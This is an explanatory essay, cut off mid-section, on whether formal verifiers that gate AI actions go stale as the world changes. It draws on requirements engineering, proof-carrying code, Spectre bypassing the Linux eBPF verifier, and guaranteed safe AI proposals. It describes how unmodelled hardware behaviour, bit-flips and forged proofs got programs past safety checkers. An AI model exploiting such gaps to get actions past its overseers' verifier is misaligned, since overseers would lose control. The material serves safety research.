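# Do fixed formal verifiers for AI actions go stale as the world changes?

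## What does a formal verifier check, and which parts can go out of date?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or machine meets a precise written statement of what it should do. A proof covers every case that the mathematical description of the system allows, not just the cases somebody tested. Engineers have applied the method to computer chips, compilers and operating systems. Some researchers now want to apply it to the actions of artificial intelligence, so that an AI system could act only after a small, trusted program had checked a proof that the action is acceptable. People could then rely on the AI's actions without understanding the AI. But the proof concerns a description of the world, and the world can change after the proof is finished so that the description no longer matches it. Software engineers were arguing about this problem long before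 anyone proposed checking an AI's actions this way.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel agency's AI agent that arranges a family's trip, booking hotels through software tools. The family caps spending at 2,000 euros, including fees. Written in a formal language, this cap is a *specification*, a statement of what must hold before an action may go ahead. A *world model* describes mathematically how the environment behaves and how actions affect it, for instance how much a booking can add to the bill. With each booking, the agent must supply a *proof* that spending stays under the cap. Each step of the proof must follow by a fixed rule from the world model, the axioms of logic or earlier steps. A *proof checker* tests every step, which is easier than finding the proof, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than finding the factors of a large number.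 The *verifier* is the program that works out which statement needs proving, runs the checker on the agent's proof, and allows or blocks the booking.

A dishonest agent gains nothing by submitting a bad proof, and Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed constraints hold for every agent, including malicious ones. But the parties must still trust the tools' descriptions of the world, and enforcement does not help them if they wrote down the wrong terms. The descriptions and the terms are the two parts of a verifier that can go out of date.

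### The world, the specification and the requirement

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) sets out a scheme that clearly shows the two places. The scheme grew out of Jackson's work with Pamela Zave, who sums up the lesson by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

A *requirement*, R, is what people want to be true in the world. Somebody who presses a lift button wants the lift to come to that floor. The specification, S, covers only what the machine can directly sense or control, such as the motor switch and the sensors in the shaft. Something has to connect the two, and that is W, a set of claims about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. (W stands for world; Jackson's own letter is E.) W is the world model in logical form, and each single claim in it is an *environment assumption*. The scheme fits in one line:

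W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone.

For the lift, Jackson gives W in numbers. With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it. After the motor goes off, the car rises 8 inches and stops. So a machine that starts the motor, waits for the sensor and cuts the power will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, without measuring the car's position or speed. If the brake wears until the car coasts for 10 inches, the same machine will stop it 1.75 inches above the floor.

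Without W, one cannot show that the specification satisfies the requirement. The lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrate this with a traffic light. The specification is that the lights are never green in crossing directions at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The first ensures the second only if drivers obey the lights and their cars work. Godfrey and colleagues then try to make these assumptions unnecessary with steel walls that rise out of the road on red and a radio link that controls the cars. W no longer has to include drivers' good behaviour, but it still has to include working hardware and a power supply. An engineer can choose which assumptions to rely on but cannot eliminate them all.

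Time does not touch the entailment. Jackson insists that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so no later fact about the environment can undo the derivation. A valid proof from 1997 is a valid proof today. It gives a reason to believe R, though, only as long as W is true. Once W is false, R may still hold by luck, but the proof no longer bears on the matter. R can change too, because people come to want something else or something more, and the old proof then establishes a thing that is no longer enough. (Writers on proof-checked agents have names for the two conditions at stake: *fidelity*, that the verifier's records stay true of the world, and *adequacy*, that meeting the specification, given true records, secures the requirement.)

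### A robot on a new floor

For example, an AI system might steer a warehouse robot, with the requirement that the robot hits nothing. The specification allows the robot to keep driving only if it could still stop within the gap to the nearest obstacle. W contains four assumptions: the brakes act within 0.2 seconds of a command, they then slow the robot by at least 2 m/s², obstacles stand still, and the sensors report the true speed and gap.

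The AI asks to drive on at 2 m/s with a shelf 1.5 m ahead. During the reaction time the robot covers speed times time. Braking from speed v at a steady rate b takes a further v²/2b, and since b is at least 2, the proof can put an upper limit on the total:

stopping distance ≤ 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m

That is less than 1.5 m, so the checker accepts the proof and the verifier approves the move. The approval is correct on the floor where the engineers measured the brakes.

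Then the warehouse gets a smoother floor, where the tyres grip half as well. The robot now brakes at only 1 m/s² and needs 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m to stop. It reaches the shelf at about 1.3 m/s, two thirds of its original speed.

If investigators run the proof checker again after the collision, it will accept the proof again, and rightly. What the steps establish is a conditional statement: if the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², the robot stops within 1.4 m. The conditional is true on both floors. On the new floor its "if" part is false, and no input to the verifier records the floor. The figure of 2 m/s² sits in the world model as a constant that somebody typed in. (A wider model that allowed for braking as weak as 1 m/s² would have blocked the move, at the price of longer gaps everywhere.)

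A verifier in this condition is *stale*, meaning that its approvals no longer support a claim about the world that they once supported, because the world or the requirement has changed. A grippier floor would not have made the verifier stale. If the robot could brake at 3 m/s², the assumption of "at least 2" would still be true, and the verifier would only require more room than the robot needs.

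### What a proof relates to what

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described the general form of the problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. Smith places a model between every computer program and the world. Programs and specifications are both written in terms of the model, and logic has a precise theory of how they correspond to it. Smith argues that there is no theory of how the model relates to the world. A "proof of correctness" therefore shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible with each other. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

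The talk opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof would have exposed the problem, because the program had not failed in terms of its model, which was too simple.

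A specification can miss its purpose even when it doesn't involve the outside world. In another of Smith's examples, a program must factor a number C by returning A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which the specification permits. If the programmer then adds that neither answer may be 1, the next version can return −1 and −14.

The argument shows that a proof supplies no evidence for the world model, but such evidence may still be available from other sources. The warehouse could measure its robots' braking on the new floor in an afternoon, and Smith says people usually rely on a program because it has long been used in the real setting. He also grants that trying to write a proof forces people to spell out their model, which counts in favour of verifiers because someone can then check the written assumptions. The list of assumptions will never be complete,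 though. In another example from the talk, a buyer who orders a refrigerator with an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees has probably not thought to exclude one that flings out projectiles.

Decades later, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson restated the point in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, adding that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If that is even roughly right, flawed requirements, which proofs don't check, cause more harm than programs that fail to meet their specifications.

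### Programs that have to keep changing

Meir Lehman had studied how IBM's operating system OS/360 grew from release to release, and in 1980 he divided programs by their relation to the world. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary on his paper of the same title, quotes the main passages. A fixed specification completely defines an S-program. An E-program mechanises a human or social activity and so becomes part of the world it models. Lehman wrote that proofs about E-programs may be "formally correct but useless".

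*Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) explains why an E-type program cannot stay as it is. The world has an unlimited number of properties and a program is finite, so its developers must leave nearly everything out. Leaving something out amounts to assuming that it does not matter. The program therefore rests on infinitely many assumptions, most of them never stated, and some fail as time passes. This is the basis for Lehman's first law of software evolution, that an E-type program becomes less and less satisfactory in use unless people continually adapt it.

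A verifier's proof checker is close to a pure S-program, since the rules of a fixed logic specify its task completely, but the verifier as a whole has E-type characteristics. According to Lehman and Ramil, components that began as S-programs take on these characteristics once they operate inside a real-world system, and a verifier that decides whether a robot may move operates inside one from its first day. They add that nobody can guarantee satisfactory results from an E-type program, however well it has performed so far and even if it satisfies a formal specification.

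Lehman's laws rest on fairly thin data. The early ones came from a single operating system, and critics objected to that and to weak results in statistical tests. A later project compared several industrial systems and found its data broadly consistent with six of the eight laws, including continuing change. But those were large products, and part of the pressure to change them came from users who wanted more functions. A small verifier for one kind of action might run for years without an edit. The part of Lehman's case that applies to verifiers is the reasoning about assumptions, which gives good grounds to expect that some assumption will eventually fail but doesn't indicate how soon.

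A program can become outdated even if it still works as designed. In *Software Aging* (1994), Parnas says that the first product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would use it because users had come to expect more. He imagines a critic objecting, as a mathematician might, that a program that is wrong in a hundred years must have been wrong when it was written, and he calls this objection "true but not really relevant".

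### Five cases, four of them staleness

The examples so far mix several kinds of failure, and the robot can help to pull them apart.

The new floor is a change in the world that made a true assumption in W false, while the specification and the requirement stayed the same. The system itself can also cause such changes. Jackson warns that a new system can alter its environment in ways that are very hard to predict, and names traffic patterns and human habits as notorious cases. Warehouse staff who learn that the robots always stop may begin to step out in front of them, and the assumption that obstacles stand still would then be false.

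Sometimes W stays true and the requirement changes. On the old floor, the robot could stop 10 cm short of the shelf. Suppose the company decides that robots must keep half a metre away from anything they approach. The brakes work as well as before and the proof is still valid, but the verifier's approval no longer guarantees the distance the company wants. No sensor on the robot could detect the change, because it is a change in company policy. The program that Parnas wrote in 1960 aged in the same way.

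The assumptions can also fail when a company moves the system, for example by shipping the robot and its verifier to a second warehouse where the floor has always been slippery, even though neither building has changed. The same can happen with the traffic light. Godfrey and colleagues ignore power cuts because they are rare in their part of the world. Where cuts are common, they suggest, the specification might call for a back-up battery to flash red lights in all directions. A design that is reasonable in one region can therefore be unsafe in another. Unlike a gradual change, a move is planned for a known day, so somebody can check the assumptions before the system starts work.

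It is harder to notice when the measurements no longer match what they are supposed to measure. Every formal term needs a rule that ties it to something in the world, which Jackson calls a designation. If a program uses the term "mother", its programmers must decide whether that includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers. Even "genetic mother" could fail in a future where one child can inherit genes from several women. The rule has to be good enough for the system's whole working life. Suppose the robot's software calculates speed by counting wheel turns, and a mechanic fits wheels that are 10 per cent larger. At a recorded 2 m/s, the robot actually moves at 2.2 m/s and needs 1.65 m to stop. It still brakes at 2 m/s², and the formula for stopping distance still holds for its actual speed, but the verifier now receives the wrong speed.

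Jackson's example of a bad designation comes from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator registered only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. This belongs to the remaining case, in which the model or the specification was *wrong from the start*. The measurement had not lost its meaning through some later change, since the fault lay in how the engineers had implemented the indicator. The radar model without a moon is another example, as is the accelerator software Lehman and Ramil mention, which left out the moon's gravitational pull.

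In the robot example, this kind of error would occur if the team had measured the brakes on an empty robot. If a loaded robot slows by only 1.5 m/s², it needs about 1.73 m to stop, and the verifier has approved unsafe gaps since the day of installation, even if no loaded robot has to brake hard until the third year. The date of an accident is therefore poor evidence of whether the verifier's assumptions were wrong from the start or became wrong later. The distinction matters because a better test before installation would have caught the effect of the load, but no such test could have measured a floor that was laid afterward.

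A world model has gone out of date, rather than being wrong from the start, if it fitted everything that its setting could present when it was installed. The model for the old warehouse floor passes that test. The models in the Greenland and heavy-load cases never fitted, because the moon was already part of the sky over Greenland in 1960 and heavy loads were part of the warehouse's routine. A critic like the one Parnas imagined could object that a model asserting that the brakes will always deliver 2 m/s² was false all along, and that the new floor only exposed this. The test avoids that objection because it considers only what the setting could present at installation. Rare events are hard to classify, since a flood that comes once in fifty years is part of the setting over a long period but a change in the world over a short one. Foreseeable changes are easier to classify. Jackson asks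 for descriptions that are good enough for the world as it will be during the system's working life, so an engineer who knew that a new floor was due fell short of that standard. The verifier still went stale, because its approvals had been good until the floor arrived.

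## How does proof-carrying code work, and what did it assume about the hardware?

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced *proof-carrying code* as a way for an operating system to run programs from untrusted authors. The supplier finds a proof that the program is safe, and the host only checks the proof. These programs ran inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which can reach all of the machine's memory. Code runs fast there, but one stray write can corrupt another user's data or crash the computer. Necula and Lee wanted evidence about the program itself, because a digital signature would show only who had written it.

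### From safety policy to approved program

The host first publishes a *safety policy*. In Jackson's scheme, the policy contains both S and W, because it states which reads and writes a program may make and also describes the processor that will carry them out. The description is an *abstract machine*, a mathematical model of the DEC Alpha chip. The only deliberate difference is that the abstract machine checks before every read or write that the address is allowed, and halts if it isn't, while the real chip makes no such check. A proof has to show that none of these checks could ever fail. The real chip can then run the same code at full speed and behave just as the abstract machine would.

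Necula and Lee derive a *condition generator* from the abstract machine. This procedure turns a program's instructions into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the memory rules. The policy also includes the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use, and a *precondition*, which is the host's guarantee about the machine's state when the program starts.

The supplier runs the generator, proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The host runs the generator again on the code it receives and checks the proof against the resulting formula. If an attacker alters the code in transit, the formula usually changes too, and the proof fails the check. Altered code that still passes the check is also safe.

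In Necula and Lee's own example, the kernel keeps a table with two words of memory for each user process, a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Before starting the program, the kernel puts the address of the tag into r0, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots inside the chip). The precondition is then:

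readable(r0) and readable(r0 + 8) and (if mem(r0) ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8))

The supplier's program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards, recording what must be true before each instruction for the rest of the program to be safe.

| | Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 ← r0 + 8 | readable(r0 + 8); readable(r0 + 8 − 8); if mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8) |
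| 2 | r0 ← mem(r0 + 8) | readable(r0 + 8); readable(r1 − 8); if mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 3 | r2 ← mem(r1 − 8) | readable(r1 − 8); if mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 4 | r0 ← r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to 7 | if r2 ≠ 0 then writable(r1) |
| 6 | mem(r1) ← r0 | writable(r1) |
| 7 | return | nothing |

The supplier must prove that the precondition implies the top row. The two differ only because the program finds the tag by adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8, so the proof needs the rule that e + 8 − 8 = e. In 64-bit arithmetic, this rule requires e to be a valid register value, and the full precondition says that r0 is one. The checker took 1.4 milliseconds to accept the proof. If the supplier had left out instruction 5, the top row would have required writable(r0 + 8) regardless of the tag. The precondition does not imply that, so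 the supplier could not have proved it.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that look at each incoming network packet and decide whether an application wants it. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which ensured that it would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and ran them on a 175 MHz Alpha over 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University.

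| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they call a toy, and it took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than checking one. The prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic.

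Once their proofs had been checked, the filters ran about ten times as fast as those of the standard Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each filter step by step and tests every access. They were also faster than filters written in a safe dialect of the language Modula-3, and about 25 per cent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, a technique that inserts a test before memory operations. The comparison with fault isolation is the best measure of the speed gained from the proofs, since Necula and Lee inserted the tests into the same hand-written code. Any method that replaced BPF's interpreter with machine code would have achieved much of the tenfold speedup. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against fault isolation. The network carried about a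 thousand packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

Loops were harder because a proof needs an *invariant* for each one, a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand, including those for a 39-instruction checksum routine that ran twice as fast as the version in the system's kernel. The supplier has to find the invariant, while the host only has to check that it holds and is strong enough for the proof.

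The experiment showed that a host could check proofs quickly enough for practical use, but it did not test whether the abstract machine matched the Alpha. Necula and Lee explain that a complete description of the processor would be extremely complex and hard to trust, and that many of its features do not matter for tasks like these. Their model therefore leaves out "the details of the pipeline, cache, timing, and interrupt behavior".

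### Shrinking the trusted part

A host that accepts proof-carrying code still has to trust the proof checker, the axioms and the condition generator. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) addresses the old question of who will verify the verifier. In one later system, the generator alone was 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it would lead the host to check a valid proof of the wrong formula.

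Appel's answer was to drop the generator. The host instead writes down, in general mathematical logic, what each instruction does to the machine, and the supplier has to prove safety directly from these definitions. The state of the machine consists of the registers r and the memory m. An instruction that loads a word from memory into register i, for example, takes the state (r, m) to a new state (r′, m′) in which

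r′(i) = m(r(j) + c), r′(x) = r(x) for every other register x, and m′ = m

The policy adds a clause that the address r(j) + c must be readable. A load from any other address has no next state, and a program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The supplier must now prove as lemmas everything that the old generator had built in, such as the rules for working backwards through a program. This gave the supplier much more work. By 2001 Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs.

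Proof-carrying code can greatly reduce the amount of code the host has to trust. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a system with 2,668 lines of trusted code, compared with 36,000 in an earlier proof-carrying system and 50,000 to 200,000 in various other systems that ran Java programs. The researchers avoided library functions because a bug in one could cause the checker to accept a false proof. The compiled checker had only 3,900 instructions, few enough for a patient person to read and confirm that the compiler had not added anything.

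Only 803 of the 2,668 lines belong to the checking program. The other 1,865 state the logic and the theorem, and 1,465 of those describe the Sparc processor's instructions. More than half of what a user must trust is therefore a description of the machine, and the team points out that an accurate checker is no use if it checks the wrong theorem. They could run a proof through a second, independent checker to catch mistakes in their own checker, but they had no second description of the machine to compare with theirs.

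The model can't be eliminated, because a theorem about what a program does to a machine depends on a description of what the machine does. Appel's design safely handles instructions missing from the model, since the host treats every program that uses one as unsafe. This may inconvenience compiler writers, but it lets no dangerous program in. The design doesn't offer the same protection when the model includes an instruction but omits one of its effects. The equation for the load specifies that one register changes and everything else in (r, m) stays the same. A real load also changes the processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data, and this affects how long later loads take. Because the state (r, m) doesn't include the cache, nobody can even state within the model that a program leaks nothing through it.

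### Faulty memory

Appel helped break a different hardware assumption. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) point out in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* that all proofs of this kind assume the computer faithfully executes its instruction set. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the program reads back a different word from the one it wrote.

Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a Java program that passed every safety check but arranged its data so that almost any flipped bit would let it take control of the system around it. When they flipped one random bit in physical memory on a machine running IBM's Java system, the program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials. Heating the memory chips to 100°C also produced errors the program could use. They warn that the technique applies to proof-carrying code as well. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors is an obvious defence, although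 makers of cheap PCs usually left it out. This defence brings the hardware closer to the proof's assumption and leaves the proof unchanged.

In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) later surveyed possible attacks more generally and listed the abstraction of the machine as one place to look for them. Vanegue was concerned about "shadow execution", meaning computation that a program can cause but its proof neither captures nor rules out. In 2018, researchers disclosed a widespread example in ordinary processors.

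### How Spectre got past the Linux verifier

Today the Linux kernel does the same job as Necula and Lee's host on a far larger scale. Its users load small programs written in *eBPF*, an extended form of the Berkeley Packet Filter, for tasks such as handling network traffic and observing the system. The kernel runs a program only after its eBPF verifier establishes that the program stays within its own memory and terminates. The program comes without a proof, so the verifier follows its possible paths itself and tracks the range of values each register could hold.

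Ordinary programming errors in a verifier have let dangerous programs through. LWN's *Privilege escalation via eBPF in Linux 4.9 and beyond* reports eight verifier bugs found by the security researcher Jann Horn, some of which allowed an eBPF program to read and write any part of the kernel's memory. In such cases the verifier accepts programs that are unsafe even under its own model, and a programmer can correct the code. The flaw that Horn and others disclosed in January 2018 was not a programming error in the verifier.

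When a processor reaches a branch whose direction isn't yet determined, it predicts the direction and starts executing the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, and the registers and memory look as if those instructions had never run. This is called *speculative execution*, and it makes processors much faster. But the discarded instructions can leave traces in the cache, which other code can detect by timing its own reads. Attacks that steal data this way are called *Spectre* attacks.

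A toy program shows what the verifier missed. It sets A and B to true, exits if A is true, exits if B is true, and otherwise performs an unsafe read. Under the rules of the instruction set, the program can never reach the read, so a verifier that follows only the paths those rules allow will approve it, and the verifier's argument is correct. But a processor that mispredicts both branches may begin the read anyway and discard the result too late to hide which memory it accessed.

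Horn (2018), writing for Google's Project Zero, described a demonstration program that could read any data in a four-gigabyte region of the kernel's memory with only ordinary user rights. It worked on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases only with a particular eBPF setting switched on.

Processors had been speculating for years before Linux acquired the eBPF verifier, so the verifier's model never matched the processors it was used on. The 2018 disclosure changed what people knew about the hardware, but the hardware itself had not changed. By the test of whether a model initially fitted everything its setting could present, this one was wrong from the start rather than stale.

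Whether the verifier's argument was wrong also depends on the requirement. The argument that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory still holds after Spectre, because the processor undoes every speculative write before it can take effect. But the argument that no user can learn what is in that memory also assumes that a program can learn the contents of an address only through a read that the instruction set lets it complete. Spectre showed this assumption to be false. Even if secrecy was never one of the verifier's stated guarantees, a rule against reading other people's memory has little point unless it keeps the contents secret, and kernel developers did treat the leak as theirs to fix.

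### What the repair cost

The developers extended the verifier to also follow paths that a processor could enter only through a wrong guess. It does this for programs from unprivileged users (those without administrative rights). In some places the kernel adds instructions that keep an address within bounds even during speculation. If the verifier found a forbidden operation on a speculative path, it rejected the program.

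Many harmless programs failed this stricter test. A talk to kernel developers, *Mitigating Spectre-PHT using Speculation Barriers in Linux eBPF* (2024), examined 364 files of compiled eBPF code from open-source projects and found that the rule affected 31 to 54 per cent of the programs. The speakers proposed adding a *speculation barrier* before the dangerous instruction to make the processor wait until it knows which way the earlier branches went. With barriers, every real application program in their collection loaded.

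In May 2025 Gerhorst submitted this change to the Linux kernel in *bpf: Fall back to nospec for Spectre v1*, and a version of it is now in the main source tree. When the verifier finds forbidden behaviour on a speculative path, it inserts a barrier and stops exploring that path. The safety argument now depends on what the barrier does. For Intel chips, Gerhorst quotes Intel's statement that no instruction after the barrier executes, even speculatively, until the earlier ones have finished. That statement is now part of the world model, and unlike the assumption that failed in 2018, it is written down, so people can check it for each new processor.

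The change also made the guarantee less portable. The kernel can reject a program on any machine, but it can use a barrier only if it can produce one for that machine's processor. Gerhorst concedes that this may slightly weaken protection on some machines, probably only those with MIPS processors, and that it is unclear whether several rarer processors are vulnerable to Spectre or have barriers at all. The alternative was to keep rejecting programs on every such machine, which would probably have been needless in the vast majority of cases. Gerhorst accepted the risk on MIPS because the kernel does not by default let unprivileged users load eBPF programs there.

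Disabling eBPF for ordinary users is now the usual precaution. A 2025 kernel security notice, reproduced in Mondoo's *arm64* entry, describes eBPF for unprivileged users as "typically disabled". The system then rejects an ordinary user's eBPF program even if it is safe. This defeats much of the verifier's purpose, since Necula and Lee had set out to make the identity of a program's author irrelevant.

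Even this restriction did not stop every attack. Some variants of Spectre exploit the record of recent branches that the processor uses to make its guesses. The Linux kernel documentation once called unprivileged eBPF the only known practical way to carry out these attacks, but it was revised after researchers found attacks that don't need eBPF. Since 2018, the developers have had to extend their model of the processor more than once, each time after someone who didn't work on the verifier discovered what was missing.

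### Proofs return to the kernel

Meanwhile, proof-carrying code has returned to its original task. The eBPF verifier rejects many safe programs because its analysis is too coarse. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that copies two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first copy returns its length, n, which is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte n and may write at most 800 − n bytes, so it must end by byte n + (800 − n) = 800. But the verifier tracks the starting point and the length separately, each as a value from 0 to 800, so it calculates that their sum could reach 1,600 and rejects the program.

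A proposal sent to the kernel's mailing list in November 2025, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, lets a proof fill such gaps. When the verifier can't establish a condition it needs, the kernel sends that condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which looks for a proof and returns it. The kernel checks the proof and resumes its analysis. The proof for the two records has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, about the size of one of the 1996 filters with its proof attached.

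This makes the kernel's security depend on the proof checker, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000 lines of this scheme's checker. Some of its algebra rules were false, and for some steps it accepted the supplier's conclusion without checking it. They forged proofs that could get unsafe programs past the safety check. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and used the proof system Lean to prove that Keel accepts a proof only if the condition follows. Keel loads the same eBPF files as the old checker, rejects the forged proofs and runs 1.3 times as fast.

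Keel's guarantee removes a serious risk, but it applies only after the verifier has stated a condition. Cai and colleagues list what a user must still trust: the eBPF verifier that produces the condition, their formal accounts of computer arithmetic, C and the kernel functions that Keel calls, the tool that prints the C code, and the C compiler. The list omits the processor, although the guarantee depends on it too. A proof that the second record ends by byte 800 doesn't limit what the processor may do speculatively before a bounds check has finished.

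*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, goes further. It would have the supplier provide the loop invariants and other facts that the verifier now has to find itself. An early prototype handles a subset of eBPF. Fink describes the safety policy as a central design problem, because it must cover the functions that the kernel offers to eBPF programs and be updated as those functions change. One of Fink's questions for the kernel developers is whether anyone can maintain such a policy.

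The proof for the two-record program relies on the kernel's copying function never reporting a length above the limit it was given. If a later version returned the full length of the record even when it had copied only part of it, and nobody updated the verifier's description of the function, the old proof would still pass, and the second copy could start beyond the end of the buffer. Unlike the verifier that Spectre defeated, this one would have gone stale, because its description was true until the kernel changed.

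## What do the guaranteed safe AI proposals fix in advance, and what may change?

The eBPF verifier has to describe a processor and some of the kernel's functions. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed putting a similar verifier in front of AI systems that drive cars, manage power grids or screen synthetic DNA. Its world model would have to describe traffic, electricity or biology, and often people as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gathered these proposals into one framework. Its seventeen co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, whose own plans differ considerably in what they hold fixed.

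### Three parts and their grades

In a *guaranteed safe* AI system, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases. The AI itself may remain a black box, because nothing it produces reaches the world until the verifier approves it.

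The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential *future* effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, and this requirement matters most for staleness. A warehouse model that met it would already have allowed for the smooth floor, so laying the floor could not have made the model false. In principle, then, a system that fully meets the definition cannot go stale, however the world changes. In practice, it is difficult to write such a model and to know that one has succeeded.

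Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The grades for world models run from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model | What a change in the world would call for (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Retraining, with no list of what changed |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Retraining the simulator |
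| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested against models that people wrote | New data, which shift the weight among candidates |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An edit to the failed claim and a new audit |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | New measurements of the objects involved |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing |

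Level 5 suits only specifications that don't depend on the world, such as a rule that the AI's answer must be a correct factorisation of a given number. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

Specifications are graded from Level 0 to Level 7, and those at higher levels don't always stay accurate for longer. At Level 1, a pool of human judges decides what is safe, and their standards will change as everyone else's do. Level 3 uses hand-written rules for limited properties, which stay as the engineers wrote them. At Level 4 the rules are in logic, but neural networks link human concepts to physical states, and these links are designations in Jackson's sense. A network that learned to recognise pedestrians before electric scooters were common may misjudge who counts as one. A Level 7 specification would never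 need an update because it would encode everything people might want in all contexts, but nobody is close to writing one.

The verifier has the longest scale, from 0 to 10. The lower half covers various kinds of testing, and a strong guarantee needs at least Level 8. Formal proofs reach Level 9, and Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which may take a few hundred lines of code. The checker is also the only component that doesn't need to change when the world does.

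### Models that allow more than can happen

A verifier can use an inexact model if all the model's errors are on the safe side. A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The warehouse assumption that the brakes deliver "at least 2 m/s²" is a small example.

To apply a result about the model to the world, we match each real state with a state in the model, which may be less detailed. Soundness requires that whenever the real system can move from one state to the next, the model can make the matching move. If both start in matching states, every real history then has a counterpart in the model, however long it runs. So if no history in the model ends in a collision, no real history does. But the model may also contain collisions that could never happen in reality, and the verifier will then block safe actions.

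Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead. The model gives each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. This handles what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes.

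Suppose the warehouse robot now shares its floor with staff, and the model lets each person walk in any direction at any speed up to 2 m/s. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1.4 m and 1.2 seconds to stop. In that time a person could come 2.4 m closer, so the verifier must require a gap of 3.8 m. In general, at speed v the robot needs

gap ≥ 0.2v + v²/4 + 2 × (0.2 + v/2)

When someone is 1.5 m away, the robot may travel at just under 0.8 m/s. The model does not rely on predictions of what staff will do, so it still holds if they begin stepping out in front of robots.

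The wider model makes the robot slower around people, including those who were never going to move. It also requires a weaker specification. A person who may do anything can walk into a parked robot, so no proof could show that the two never touch. A verifier can at most establish something like "the robot is never moving when it touches someone". The limit of 2 m/s is also still a claim about the world, so the verifier would go stale if the company handed out scooters that do 6 m/s.

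### Approvals with an expiry date

Dalrymple and colleagues do not propose a permanently fixed model. In a footnote, they tell readers to assume "distributional shift", meaning that the situations a system meets will come to differ from those its developers had data on. They expect powerful AI to add to this shift, because using it creates unprecedented situations.

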